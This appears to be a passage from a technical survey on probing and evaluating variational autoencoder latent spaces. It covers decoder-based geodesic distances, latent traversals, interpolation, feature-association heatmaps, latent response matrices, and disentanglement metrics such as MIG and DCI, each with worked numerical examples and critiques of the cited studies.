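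A better measure of distance counts how much the decoded output changes along the way. Arvanitidis, Hansen and Hauberg (2017), in *Latent Space Oddity*, developed such a measure for VAEs. It uses the decoder metric that also determines the alignment cost, with an additional term for the decoder's uncertainty:

M(z) = JμᵀJμ + JσᵀJσ

Jμ and Jσ are the Jacobians of the decoder's mean output and its standard deviation. The squared length of a small step d is dᵀM(z)d. M is called a pullback metric because it transfers the ordinary distance between outputs back to the latent space. Adding up the lengths of the small steps along a path gives the path's length, and the shortest path between two points is a geodesic.

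The tanh decoder shows how much the two kinds of distance can differ. With ℓ = 0.2, the class centres of the prototype model lie at ±0.905. A step of 0.1 from the boundary changes the output by 0.46a, while the same step outward from a class centre changes it by 0.00015a, about 3,000 times less.

Now take three points, with A at the class centre 0.905, B at 0.1 and C at −0.1. If the decoder's uncertainty is constant, the distances are:

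| Pair | Distance on the map | Distance through the decoder |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.805 | 0.54a |
| B and C | 0.2 | 0.92a |

On the map, B is much closer to C than to A, but its decoded image is closer to A's, and A and B belong to the same class. Arvanitidis and colleagues begin with a similar example, a map of the digits 0 and 1. The decoder-based distance also doesn't compress large differences. It is almost exactly 2a between the two class centres, so it grows tenfold if the prototypes become ten times as different.

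The uncertainty term is important away from the data. Beyond the class centres, the tanh decoder's output barely changes with distance. Under the first term alone, even a long path through empty space therefore adds almost no length, and a geodesic on a plane could use it as a shortcut. If the decoder's uncertainty increases away from the data, the second term makes the shortcut longer.

Ordinary VAEs rarely provide suitable uncertainty estimates. Many public implementations fix the variance, which makes the uncertainty term in the distance calculation zero everywhere. Arvanitidis and colleagues found that a standard variance network gave arbitrary values in regions without data, because training does not constrain it there. They replaced it with a network whose uncertainty estimates rise with distance from centres placed among the encoded training items.

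They then tested both kinds of distance by clustering handwritten digits. For each of three sets of digits, they trained a VAE on 1,000 images per digit and grouped the latent points with k-means, a method that assigns each point to the nearest of a few cluster centres. The F-measure, which is 100% when the groups match the digits perfectly, was much higher with distances through the decoder:

| Digits | Straight-line distance | Distance through the decoder |
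|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 77.6% | 94.3% |
| 3, 4, 7 | 77.8% | 89.5% |
| 5, 6, 9 | 64.9% | 81.1% |

This is good evidence that straight-line distance can hide groups in the data. It is weaker evidence that the new distances are right in general, because the test only measures how well they separate digits. The result also depends on the redesigned uncertainty, in which the user sets how sharply distances grow at the edge of the data.

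Arvanitidis and colleagues also found that images along a geodesic changed more smoothly than those along a straight line. But a smooth sequence may be less typical of the data. In the tanh example, ten images spaced evenly by decoder distance would include eight blends. A geodesic can go around some walls, as Kalinin notes, but it must still cross the one that separates its endpoints.

Straight lines in a latent space can be close to geodesics. Shao, Kumar and Fletcher (2017), in *The Riemannian Geometry of Deep Generative Models*, found this in VAEs trained on CelebA and on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. The decoded images formed surfaces with surprisingly little curvature. This may explain why moving in a straight line through a latent space often gives plausible images.

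Even when the shortest path is straight, its length in latent space can be a poor measure of distance. With a single latent coordinate, there is only one direct path between two points, so the geodesic is always a straight line, but the tanh decoder stretches some parts of it thousands of times more than others. Shao and colleagues caution that the remaining differences between latent and geodesic distances may matter in some applications, and that they tested only one type of network on two datasets.

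### Distances that survive retraining

Distances measured through the decoder may also be more stable than the coordinates. Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues (2025) prove in *Identifying metric structures of deep latent variable models* that geodesic distances are identifiable under certain conditions, even if the coordinates are not.

In the proof, two models generate the same data distribution and can produce exactly the same set of outputs. Each point in the first latent space therefore has a partner in the second that decodes to the same output. A path in one space then has a partner path in the other that decodes to the same sequence of outputs, so the two paths have the same length when measured through the decoder.

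Straight-line distance, by contrast, can change even when the images do not. In the earlier example, a nonlinear transformation mixed size and brightness without changing their even distribution over a square. The centre of the square stays in place, but the distance from it to the point that starts at (0.98, 0.5) grows from 0.48 to 0.60. A decoder can compensate so that all the images stay the same, and the geodesic distance then stays the same too. Syrota and colleagues show that straight-line distances can be identifiable only if the decoder's outputs form a surface without curvature.

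Besides a smooth decoder, the theorem has four main conditions:

- The latent space is closed and bounded, a technical requirement that restricting attention to a finite region satisfies.
- The decoder never maps two latent points to the same output.
- At every point, a small step in any latent direction changes the output.
- All the models under comparison can produce exactly the same set of outputs.

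An ordinary VAE may not satisfy the second condition. A coordinate that the decoder ignores violates both the second and third conditions, so one would first have to remove such collapsed coordinates. Two networks trained on finite data will also not produce exactly the same set of outputs, so the theorem describes an ideal case.

Syrota and colleagues trained 30 models from different random starts and measured the distances between the same 100 pairs of test images in each. They divided the standard deviation of each distance across the models by its mean. One experiment used three MNIST digits and a two-coordinate VAE designed to satisfy the conditions. The other used CelebA and a 64-coordinate VAE, for which they checked the third condition but not the second.

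In both experiments, the geodesic distances varied less on average than the straight-line ones. The difference was clear, with t-statistics of −8.64 for MNIST and −22.33 for CelebA. The published p-values are 1.00 only because the test's null hypothesis was the expected result, that geodesic distances vary less. For CelebA, the images along an example geodesic looked much like those along the straight line, so two paths can produce nearly identical images even though one gives a more reliable distance.

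Syrota and colleagues calculated geodesics with ensembles of eight decoders, and part of the gain may come simply from averaging over them, which can reduce random variation. The calculation is also slow, because each distance requires a separate search for the shortest path.

A stable distance is not necessarily useful. Syrota and colleagues give the example of a distance that is 0 between identical points and 1 between all others, which is identifiable but reveals almost nothing. Geodesic distance is more informative, but it depends on how one measures differences between outputs. If one compares pixels, shifting a large object may add more to the distance than a small defect that matters to a doctor. Syrota and colleagues argue that choosing the measure openly is an advantage, and that the choice is easier when the data are in physical units.

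### Flattening a larger latent space

Most VAEs have more than two active coordinates, so people often use t-SNE or UMAP to draw the latent space as a flat scatter plot. Both methods are designed mainly to keep each item close to its nearest neighbours, and they are good at showing that groups exist. They plot data rather than samples from the prior, so a class with 50 of 1,000 items gets 50 dots, however small its share of the prior.

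Methods such as t-SNE usually take a list of posterior means and compare them by straight-line distance. The plot therefore omits the width of each posterior and relies on distances that the decoder may stretch very unevenly. Its blank areas are also hard to interpret. In the ±0.94 example, the wall contains 11% of the prior, but on a t-SNE plot it might appear as a blank strip whose width has no fixed relation to the wall's real width. Without a way to decode points on the plot, a reader can't tell whether the strip is a border where the decoder produces blends or a region that the model never uses. Interactive tools that show the item behind each dot don't help here, because blank areas have no dots.

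Projections can also hide boundaries completely. Kalinin warns that a two-dimensional view of a higher-dimensional space can mix the interiors of regions with their boundaries. For example, if two classes differ only in the third of ten coordinates, they overlap in a plot of the first two.

Principal component analysis lets one decode any point on its plane, but the plane may show only a small part of the space. If an ideally trained model has ten coordinates that are all precise and uncorrelated, their posterior means have nearly equal variances, and a plot of the first two components shows about a fifth of the total variance.

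Distances between groups are the least reliable feature of a flat plot. Syrota and colleagues show two models trained separately on the same gene-activity data. The clusters look similar in both, but the relationships between them differ considerably. They also cite a dispute among biologists about reading two-dimensional plots of single cells. Chari and Pachter criticised the practice in *The Specious Art of Single-Cell Genomics* (2023), and Lause, Berens and Kobak defended it in 2024.

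Flattening a latent space into a two-dimensional drawing can distort distances, which Syrota and colleagues overlook when they suggest that identifiable distances would have made the dispute unnecessary. With three latent coordinates, four equally common and equally dissimilar classes can form a tetrahedron, in which every pair is the same distance apart and shares a boundary. No flat drawing can reproduce this, because at most three points on a plane can be equally far from one another. If the drawing places the classes at the corners of a square, two of the six pairs look 41% farther apart than the others.

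## Changing a coordinate and watching the output

When a latent space has too many coordinates to map, one can still move a single latent point, decode it and see what changes. Most probing methods are variations on this, differing mainly in where they start, how far they move the point and how they compare the outputs.

### Latent traversals

A latent traversal starts from an encoded item or a point drawn from the prior. The researcher sets one coordinate to a series of values, keeps the others fixed and decodes each point. Someone then looks at the resulting row of images and gives the coordinate a name such as "rotation".

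The row shows what the coordinate does from that starting point only. Take a decoder with two coordinates whose output is a single number, the brightness of a shape relative to its background, equal to z₁ × z₂. Traversals of z₁ then give:

| Fixed value of z₂ | z₁ = −2 | z₁ = −1 | z₁ = 0 | z₁ = 1 | z₁ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |

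Raising z₁ brightens the shape, darkens it or does nothing, depending on the starting point. Changing either coordinate alone from the origin, an obvious starting point because the prior peaks there, leaves the output unchanged. Both coordinates would therefore look collapsed, although together they determine the output completely. Averaging the change over many starting points doesn't reveal their effect, because the increases and decreases cancel. Averaging the squared change does reveal it, but doesn't show its direction.

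A traversal also requires choosing a range of values. *Towards Evaluating Robustness of Prompt Adherence in Text to Image Models* (2025) describes VAEs in which some coordinates had a standard deviation far below 1 across the data. The traversals ran from 1.5 times the lowest value in a batch of 128 images to 1.5 times the highest, instead of the usual −3 to 3. Some rows of images still showed no noticeable change.

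For a coordinate with a standard deviation of 0.3, this range would be roughly −1.2 to 1.2. Whether −3 to 3 is too wide depends on whether only the posterior means have a small spread or the samples do too. If only the means do, the posteriors themselves may be broad. In the linear VAE described earlier, the variance of the means and the posterior variance add up to 1, so the decoder has trained on values as far out as 3 even though the means of real images stay close to zero. The wide range then shows what the decoder can produce, and the narrow one shows how real images differ. If the samples also have a small spread, the decoder has had no training on most of the wide range.

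Changing a coordinate in large steps can miss small clusters of rare items. For example, five images at evenly spaced values from −3 to 3 are 1.5 apart, which is enough to skip such a cluster.

In *LatentExplainer*, Zhu, Choi and colleagues (2024) use GPT-4o, a model that accepts both images and text, to describe the rows. For a model that should be disentangled, they decode two rows for the same coordinate from different starting values and ask GPT-4o to describe the pattern of change in one sentence. They repeat the question several times and measure how similar the answers are. If the average similarity is high enough, the method returns the answer most similar to the others. Otherwise it returns "No clear explanation".

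Using two starting points is better than using one, but the prompt includes the claim that both rows show the same pattern "despite other variations", which the second row could have been used to test. With the product decoder, one row may get brighter while the other gets darker, and this wording makes a description that covers both more likely. Agreement among the answers shows that GPT-4o is consistent, but it could consistently give a wrong description.

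### Interpolation and latent arithmetic

Interpolation starts from two items, A and B. One encodes both, decodes evenly spaced points on the line between them, and gets a row of images that turns one into the other:

z(t) = (1 − t) × z_A + t × z_B, with t running from 0 to 1

Latent arithmetic uses differences between latent points instead of single coordinates. For example, one subtracts the average latent position of faces without glasses from that of faces with glasses, adds the difference to the position of another face, and decodes the result. If the decoded face has glasses, the difference seems to represent glasses.

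A smooth interpolation is weak evidence that the model has learned something meaningful. A decoder made of standard network layers is a continuous function even before training, so sufficiently small steps always give a smooth row of outputs. Smoothness at a particular step size shows only that the output changes little between steps of that size.

Neither method shows whether individual coordinates have meanings. As described earlier, the encoder and decoder can compensate for a linear change of coordinates. Such a change preserves midpoints and differences, so every interpolation and sum decodes to the same images as before. These tests would therefore give the same result for a model with one factor per coordinate and a version of it with the factors thoroughly mixed across coordinates.

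Adding the difference may also change age, as with the classifier direction for glasses described earlier. If 80% of the people with glasses are old and 20% of those without are, the difference includes 60% of the shift from young to old. A difference may also have different effects in different parts of the latent space. In the product decoder, subtracting the codes of dark shapes from those of bright ones at z₂ = 1 gives an increase in z₁. Adding this increase to the code of a shape with z₂ = −1 makes the shape darker.

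Some straight paths through latent space decode to abrupt jumps or unrealistic images. In *Exploring the Latent Space of Autoencoders with Interventional Assays*, Leeb, Bauer and colleagues (2022) trained a VAE with two latent coordinates on points from a double helix. The straight line between two latent points decoded to a path that jumped between the helix's two strands twice. In a model trained on 3DShapes, a straight path produced blurred, unrealistic shadows halfway along.

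Interpolations between data points are not guaranteed to stay in a relevant part of the data distribution. On the ring of orientations described earlier, the point halfway between two opposite orientations decodes to a blurred disc. Vanbrabant, Thys and colleagues (2026) acknowledge the lack of a guarantee in *From Embeddings to Exploration*, but earlier in the paper they write that interpolations always stay in a relevant part of the distribution.

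### Automatic comparison of two outputs

Bairouk and colleagues automatically name each of the 32 coordinates of their driving VAE after the kind of object in the 10% of pixels that change most when the coordinate changes. To find these pixels, their assistant decodes two points, two standard deviations of the image's posterior above and below the encoded value, and subtracts the second decoded image from the first.

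The description identifies where the image changes but not how. A coordinate that shifts the edge of the road and one that changes the road's brightness could get the same label. The published algorithm also uses the signed difference, so the top 10% normally excludes pixels that get darker as the coordinate rises.

Comparing only two outputs can hide an effect completely. After a 45° rotation of its axes, the product decoder outputs (a² − b²)/2. For an image with a = 0, raising or lowering a by the same amount gives the same brightness, although both outputs differ from the original.

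The step size has a less obvious consequence. The posterior is narrow for an informative coordinate and broad for an idle one, so the assistant moves the most informative coordinates least. In the linear VAE, with β times the noise variance equal to 1, the distance between the two decoded outputs is:

| Data variance along the direction | ± 2 posterior standard deviations | ± 2 on the latent axis |
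|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 8.0 |
| 100 | 4.0 | 39.8 |

Steps scaled to the posterior's width separate active coordinates from collapsed ones. They also make all strongly active coordinates look about equally important, because training sets each posterior's width according to how much error the decoder can tolerate.

Bairouk and colleagues also pass the moved points to the network that steers the car. A coordinate's impact score is the average absolute difference in the steering command across three pairs of points: raised and original, lowered and original, and raised and lowered. The score connects a coordinate to a steering decision, which a row of images cannot do. Because the steps follow the posterior, the score measures how much the encoder's uncertainty could alter the steering.

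The scores ranged from 0.1 to 2.5 for the 10% of images with the largest steering errors and from 0 to 0.5 for the 10% with the smallest. Bairouk and colleagues suggest using the scores to find situations in which the model may fail. The high-scoring coordinates may not cause the errors, since difficult scenes could make the steering both less accurate and more sensitive.

### Feature-association heatmaps

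A row of decoded outputs is hard to read when the data are not images. Lang and colleagues replace it with a table that has one row per coordinate and one column per feature of the data. They call the method feature variance heterogeneity via latent traversal. For each item and each coordinate, it works as follows:

1. Draw values for all the other coordinates from the item's posterior and hold them fixed.
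2. Give the chosen coordinate up to 1,000 evenly spaced values and decode each point.
3. For every feature, calculate the variance of its decoded values.

Each entry in the table is the average of these variances over the items, and a heatmap can display the whole table. For images, each feature is a pixel, so each coordinate has its own picture, which is bright where changing the coordinate changes the image.

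For a nearly linear decoder, an entry is approximately the squared sensitivity of the feature to the coordinate, multiplied by the variance of the values tried. Variances can't cancel, so the product decoder would show a clear effect for both coordinates. But doubling the range quadruples an entry, so entries for different coordinates can be compared only if their ranges are comparable. Lang and colleagues got better results with ranges centred on each item's posterior mean than with a fixed range around zero. They allow the width to be constant or proportional to the posterior's standard deviation. A proportional width has the same levelling effect as the steps in the driving assistant.

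In tests on two simulated tables with known factors, the heatmaps closely matched the true associations and did not make surplus coordinates look informative. Real data has no known factors to check the heatmaps against. In a table of 3,918 white wines, one coordinate mostly affected fixed acidity, citric acid and pH, a second chlorides, and a third volatile acidity. A fourth affected density, alcohol, residual sugar and total sulphur dioxide, and the other two were uninformative.

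These groupings are plausible, but the heatmap doesn't show the direction of each change. Sugar makes wine denser and alcohol makes it less dense, so it matters whether the fourth coordinate raises both or raises one while lowering the other. A few ordinary traversals would show which it does, at least near their starting points.

The same procedure can vary a known label. Lang and colleagues trained a conditional VAE with each wine's quality score as the label, then changed the score while keeping the latent coordinates fixed. Alcohol changed most, with a variance of 0.54, followed by density at 0.25, volatile acidity at 0.17 and chlorides at 0.14. This shows which features the decoder associates with quality, not necessarily which ones cause it.

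### Matching coordinates across runs

Lang and colleagues train each model several times, usually ten, and average the heatmaps. Since the order of the coordinates changes from run to run, they first match them:

1. In each run, divide the coordinates into two clusters by KL divergence, and treat the cluster with the higher average as informative.
2. Take the run with the most informative coordinates as the reference.
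3. Calculate the correlation between the heatmap row of every informative coordinate in the reference and that of every informative coordinate in another run.
4. Match the pair with the highest correlation, remove both, and repeat until no correlation exceeds a chosen threshold.
5. Match the remaining coordinates at random.

The matching takes under a minute per run and corrects for differences in the order of the coordinates. Differences in sign don't affect it, because the heatmap values are unsigned. But it cannot undo mixing. Suppose a dataset has ten features, and in one run coordinate A affects only the first feature and coordinate B only the second. In another run, the axes are rotated by 45°, so each coordinate affects both features equally. The heatmap row of A then has a correlation of 0.67 with the row of either rotated coordinate. If the matching threshold is lower than this,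 A can be matched with one of them, and the averaged heatmap shows A with three quarters of its effect on one feature and a quarter on the other, a pattern that neither run has.

The random matching in the last step can have a similar effect. If an informative coordinate appears in only one run, the average combines it with unrelated coordinates from the other runs. Reporting the correlation of every match along with the averaged heatmap would reveal both problems.

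### Latent responses

Leeb and colleagues use the encoder to measure what a change to the latent point does. Their method needs no labels and no human judgement of images:

1. Draw a latent point z from the prior.
2. Replace coordinate j with a new random value and keep the rest.
3. Decode the original point and the changed one.
4. Encode both outputs again and record the posterior means.
5. Compare the two sets of means, coordinate by coordinate.

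They call the result of decoding and encoding a point its latent response, h(z). Decoders learn to give nearly the same output for all points within a posterior, so a second encoding should remove small displacements that carry no information. Repeating the steps for many points gives the response matrix, with entries

M_jk = √(½ × average of [h_k(changed z) − h_k(z)]²)

The entry in row j and column k measures how much changing coordinate j moves the re-encoded value of coordinate k. The factor of ½ is there because the squared difference between two independent draws from a standard Gaussian averages 2. The diagonal entry M_jj is 1 if the encoder recovers coordinate j perfectly and 0 if the coordinate has collapsed.

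The main example is a β-VAE with β = 4 and 24 coordinates, trained on 3DShapes. The published matrix covers 11 coordinates, all with diagonal entries of at least 0.75. Three of them illustrate the other entries:

| Coordinate changed | Response of 4 | Response of 20 | Response of 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.52 |
| 20 | 0.17 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| 21 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.75 |

Changing coordinate 4 has a large effect on the re-encoded value of coordinate 21, but changing 21 hardly affects 4. The matrix shows this difference, which a table of correlations could not, because correlations are symmetric.

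Leeb and colleagues used the known factors of the 3DShapes dataset to interpret the coordinates. In a second version of the matrix, the replacement values come only from images that differ in one factor, such as floor colour. A coordinate that still produces a response must be able to change that factor. The model used one coordinate for scale and two for each of the other five factors: floor colour, wall colour, object colour, orientation and shape.

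Most of these pairs respond to each other about equally; the two entries for floor colour, for example, are 0.18 and 0.16. Leeb and colleagues recommend treating such a pair as a single variable, which makes sense for a property like hue that forms a circle. Someone who traversed each coordinate separately would have to work out from two incomplete rows that the coordinates belong together.

The one-way effect of coordinate 20 on coordinate 4 is harder to interpret. A standard correlation-based measure attributes scale partly to coordinate 4, while the response matrix attributes it almost entirely to coordinate 20. Leeb and colleagues conclude that coordinate 20 controls scale and also affects shape indirectly, through coordinate 4. The claim about scale is well supported, but the indirect effect on shape is doubtful, because the decoder still receives the original value of coordinate 4 when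 only coordinate 20 changes, so the effect on the image cannot pass through coordinate 4. The change in scale may instead lead the encoder to estimate the shape differently.

Every entry has this ambiguity because it depends on both what the decoder does and how the encoder encodes the result. The matrix also misses image changes that don't affect the encoder's output, and its entries are less reliable when the decoded image is unlike the training data.

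To examine two coordinates more closely, Leeb and colleagues calculate h(z) − z at every point of a grid. The resulting arrows show where repeated decoding and encoding would carry each point. Places where the arrows converge indicate where the data lie, and places where they spread apart may be holes. The map for the two floor-colour coordinates had ten sharp points of convergence, one for each floor colour in the data. On the double helix, a path that stayed in areas of convergence gave a much more reasonable interpolation than the straight line. The maps follow the latent axes, so they miss structure in other directions, and Leeb and colleagues acknowledge that the maps do not scale well to large latent spaces.

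### Interactive tools

Interactive tools let people choose the points to decode. In the simplest, each coordinate has a slider, and moving it changes the image. Vanbrabant and colleagues describe several others. VAE Explainer shows MNIST digits on a two-dimensional latent map, and the Identikit Game asks players to turn one image into another by adjusting latent coordinates. These tools make it easy to try many starting points, but users still have to decide where to look and remember what they have seen.

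Vanbrabant and colleagues use a VAE to explore the behaviour of a separate image classifier. Their system, LAPEX, has a β-VAE trained on the same images as the classifier. LAPEX samples a grid of latent points, decodes each one and passes the image to the classifier. The colour of each grid cell shows the predicted class, and its saturation shows the classifier's confidence. Users can also select two cells and move a slider between them to see where the prediction changes.

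If the VAE has more than two coordinates, the grid lies on the plane of the first two principal components. The model of clothing images has 16 coordinates, so the other 14 components stay at their average values and the grid covers only a two-dimensional slice of the space. The predictions on the grid are also for decoded images, which the VAE blurs. A classifier may respond to that blur, so LAPEX also shows the classifier's predictions for the original images.

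Sixteen people with a computer science background tried LAPEX and a static t-SNE plot. They scored 90% with LAPEX and 63% with the plot when explaining how to alter an image to change the prediction. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 4 to 52 percentage points, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. The two tools also displayed different data, since the t-SNE plot showed the classifier's output activations rather than a latent space. Scores for finding the boundary between two classes did not differ significantly.

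The study also revealed a risk that LAPEX could lead people to trust the classifier more where there is no data. Participants ranked three regions, one of them empty, by how far they trusted the classifier there. LAPEX filled the empty region with generated images and confident predictions, and nine people ranked it higher than they had with the static plot. Five of them moved it above a region of real but overlapping data, and four above a region with a single clear class. Vanbrabant and colleagues recommend marking generated images clearly and showing how far they are from the nearest real ones.

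A feature added after the study compares selected classes using two latent coordinates instead of principal components. The system takes 32 encoded images, moves each coordinate up and down by 3, and chooses the two coordinates whose decoded pairs look least alike. This feature has not been tested with users.

### How the effort grows

The number of traversals grows in proportion to the number of coordinates, but the number of pairs grows with its square. With ten values per coordinate and one starting point, a complete inspection would require:

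| Coordinates | Rows of 10 images | Pairs, each with a grid of 100 images | Images in all the grids |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 100 |
| 10 | 10 | 45 | 4,500 |
| 32 | 32 | 496 | 49,600 |
| 256 | 256 | 32,640 | 3,264,000 |

At 30 seconds per grid, checking every pair of coordinates would take a person about four hours for a 32-coordinate model and 272 hours for a 256-coordinate model. Each additional starting point would add the same amount of time.

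Computers can do much of this work. The heatmap method decodes once for every combination of item, coordinate and value, so 1,000 images, 15 coordinates and 1,000 values require 15 million decodings per trained model. Lang and colleagues report that the method took about 14 minutes for MNIST and an hour for CelebA on powerful graphics processors, while training the models took two and four minutes respectively.

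The response matrix covers all pairs more cheaply, because each re-encoding gives the response of every coordinate at once. But its entries do not show whether the effect of one coordinate depends on the value of another, as in the product decoder. To test for this, one can decode four points, with each of the two coordinates at a low and a high value, and calculate

f(high, high) − f(high, low) − f(low, high) + f(low, low)

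The result is zero if the two effects add up. For the product decoder with values of −1 and 1, it is 4. Testing all pairs from one starting point takes 529 decodings with 32 coordinates and 32,897 with 256. A person would then only have to look at the pairs with large results. Testing interactions among three coordinates would take another 4,960 decodings in the smaller model and about 2.8 million in the larger one.

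## Scoring and testing what a coordinate encodes

Someone who names a coordinate "size" after a few traversals can test that claim on a dataset with known factors, such as dSprites.

### Linear probes

A linear probe is a simple model that predicts a factor from the latent coordinates. For a numerical factor such as size, it calculates

predicted size = w₁μ₁ + … + w_dμ_d + b

where μ₁ to μ_d are the posterior means of an image. A regression chooses the weights on one set of images, and a second set shows how well they work. The usual measure is R², the share of the variance in true size that the predictions account for. For a category such as shape, logistic regression takes the place of the linear formula.

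A probe that uses every coordinate can show whether the latent space encodes size, but not which coordinates encode it. Rotating the space does not affect the probe's accuracy, because its weights can rotate to match. To test whether one coordinate encodes size, the probe has to use that coordinate alone. Suppose size and brightness are independent standard Gaussians and each has its own coordinate. A probe for size then has an R² of 1 on the first coordinate and 0 on the second. After a 45° rotation, it has an R² of 0.5 on either coordinate, while a probe that uses both still has an R² of 1.

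A low R² does not prove the factor is absent. In Kalinin's folded arrangement, strokes go from thin to thick, back to thin, then to thick again along one coordinate. If the three stretches are equally long and evenly filled, the coordinate determines the thickness exactly, yet a linear probe has an R² of about 0.01.

### The mutual information gap

Mutual information also captures curved and folded relationships. It measures how much knowing a coordinate z reduces the uncertainty about a factor v:

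I(z; v) = H(v) − H(v | z)

H is entropy, here in bits. Chen and colleagues built a score on it in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* (2018), the paper that also introduced β-TCVAE. To calculate their mutual information gap (MIG), as *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) sets out, one first fills in a table with the mutual information between every coordinate and every factor. For each of the K factors, one subtracts the second-highest value from the highest and divides by the factor's entropy. The score is the average:

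MIG = (1/K) × Σₖ [I(best coordinate; vₖ) − I(second-best coordinate; vₖ)] / H(vₖ)

Take a model with two coordinates, A and B, and two factors:

| Factor | Entropy | Shared with A | Shared with B | Gap divided by entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.70 |
| Rotation | 2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

The MIG is (0.70 + 0.05)/2 = 0.375. This average hides the fact that one coordinate is clearly the most informative about size, while none stands out for rotation. It also hides the fact that coordinate A is the most informative about both factors. Calling A "size" would be misleading, because it also holds 0.6 bits about rotation. Swapping the 0.6 and the 0.5 would make A a somewhat purer size coordinate but leave the MIG at 0.375.

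In the extreme case, A could determine both size and rotation while B encoded nothing. The MIG would then be a perfect score of 1, even though changing A would change both factors. *FAVAE* (2019), which applies VAEs to sequences, reports that a large β can cause this on simple data, and excludes such cases from its results.

The MIG can also be low when every coordinate has a clear meaning. The β-VAE that Leeb and colleagues examined used two coordinates for each of five factors and one for scale. If the two coordinates in each pair are equally informative about their factor, those five factors have a gap of zero, and the MIG cannot exceed 1/6, or about 0.17. For β-VAEs with the same β and number of coordinates, Leeb and colleagues report a MIG of 0.17 and a DCI disentanglement score, explained below, of 0.67.

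Scores published under the name MIG are not always comparable. *On the relationship between disentanglement and multi-task learning* (2021) divides each gap by the factor's total mutual information with the coordinates instead of by the factor's entropy. With this change, the score for the table above is 0.43. A factor that shares only 0.01 bits with one coordinate and nothing with any other would count as perfectly encoded.

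Chen and colleagues used samples from the posteriors, while *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) uses posterior means, sorted into 20 bins. *Disentanglement by means of action-induced representations* (2026) calculates the scores both ways and finds that they are lower with samples, because of the noise. But samples can give higher scores when there are idle coordinates like those described earlier, whose means are faint copies of an active coordinate's means. Such a copy makes the gap zero when it is calculated from means, but not when it is calculated from samples.

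### The DCI scores

Eastwood and Williams introduced three scores in 2018, for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, known together as DCI. One trains a model to predict each factor from all the coordinates and records how important each coordinate was to each prediction. Informativeness measures how good the predictions are, much as a probe does. The other two describe how the importance is spread:

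disentanglement of coordinate i = 1 − H(Pᵢ)/log K

completeness of factor j = 1 − H(Qⱼ)/log d

Pᵢ lists the share of coordinate i's importance that falls on each of the K factors, and Qⱼ lists the share of factor j's importance that falls on each of the d coordinates. Disentanglement is 1 for a coordinate that matters to only one factor and 0 for one that matters equally to all of them. The overall disentanglement score gives more weight to coordinates with more total importance.

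If we use the mutual information in the table as the importance, disentanglement is 0.01 for coordinate A and 0.35 for B, with a weighted average of 0.12. Swapping the 0.6 and the 0.5 raises the average to 0.17, so this score reflects the swap that left the MIG unchanged. Completeness is 0.50 for size and 0.01 for rotation. Reporting disentanglement and completeness separately shows whether coordinates mix factors, factors are spread over coordinates, or both.

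### Missing labels, conflicting scores and correlated factors

All these scores require the true value of every factor, which is rarely available outside synthetic data. Lang and colleagues say they developed their label-free heatmaps for this reason. With partial labels, such as CelebA's attribute list, one can score only the labeled factors.

The scores also disagree. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders*, calculated five of them for six types of VAE on 3DShapes. Two that have not come up yet are SAP, the gap between the two coordinates that best predict a factor, and the FactorVAE score. For the latter, one takes groups of images that share one factor, finds the coordinate that varies least within each group, and checks how reliably it identifies the shared factor. Four of the six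 models scored as follows:

| Model | DCI disentanglement | MIG | SAP | FactorVAE score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 0.67 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.77 |
| β-VAE | 0.81 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.87 |
| DIP-VAE-II | 0.87 | 0.09 | 0.23 | 1.00 |
| VQ-VAE | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.23 |

DIP-VAE-II gets an almost perfect result on one score and 0.09 on another. The fifth score, from the original β-VAE paper, was between 0.225 and 0.238 for all six models. Guessing among six factors would give about 0.17, so either that score or its implementation was of little use here. The choice of score therefore matters in practice. Locatello and colleagues also found this when settings chosen with one score did less well on another.

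Correlated factors cause a different kind of error. Suppose half the people in a collection of photographs have long hair, half are women, and the two labels agree in 90% of cases. Each label then has an entropy of 1 bit, and their mutual information is 0.53 bits. A model that encoded hair length and gender perfectly in separate coordinates would have a MIG of only 0.47, because each coordinate also carries information about the other factor. If a model encoded gender but not hair length, a probe for hair length would still be right 90% of the time.

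Leeb and colleagues propose replacing correlation with intervention. Their causal disentanglement score uses the re-encoded outputs described in the previous section to measure how much of each coordinate's effect falls on a single factor. It was higher than DCI disentanglement for all eight settings of β and latent size that they tried on 3DShapes, for example 0.72 against 0.67. Spurious correlations may lower the DCI score, as they suggest, but the formulas also differ. A coordinate with 70% of its effect on one of six factors and 6% on each of the others would score 0.64 with their formula and 0.39 with the DCI formula, even without any spurious correlation.

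### Which pixels a coordinate depends on

Attribution methods estimate how much each pixel of an input contributed to a value inside a network. Applied to a latent coordinate, they produce a picture, called a saliency map, that might show what the coordinate means. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, tested this on 120 VAEs trained on MNIST, with three latent coordinates each, and 120 trained on dSprites, with six each. Each dataset had 20 models for every combination of model type (β-VAE or β-TCVAE) and β (1, 5 or 10).

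For every test image, one study mapped which parts of the image each coordinate depends on, then used correlation to measure how much the maps of different coordinates overlapped. If disentangled coordinates depend on different parts of an image, the overlap should fall as β rises. It fell only slightly on MNIST (rank correlation with β of −0.15) and increased on dSprites (0.43).

Even in the model with the least overlap for each dataset, a coordinate could respond strongly to one image and hardly at all to a similar one. One coordinate depended on the interior of one square and only on the edges of another. Several coordinates often depended on the same part of an image.

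Crabbé and van der Schaar explain that different factors need not occupy different pixels. The position and scale of a shape can both be read from its edges, so two perfectly disentangled coordinates may have nearly the same map. This explanation is convincing, so overlapping maps are not evidence of mixed factors.

The rise on dSprites is harder to interpret. The experiment uses β as a stand-in for disentanglement, but disentanglement also depends heavily on the random initialization. A higher β also leaves more coordinates idle. If some idle coordinates copy active ones, their maps would be almost the same, which could account for part of the increase in overlap.

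### Activation patching and mediation

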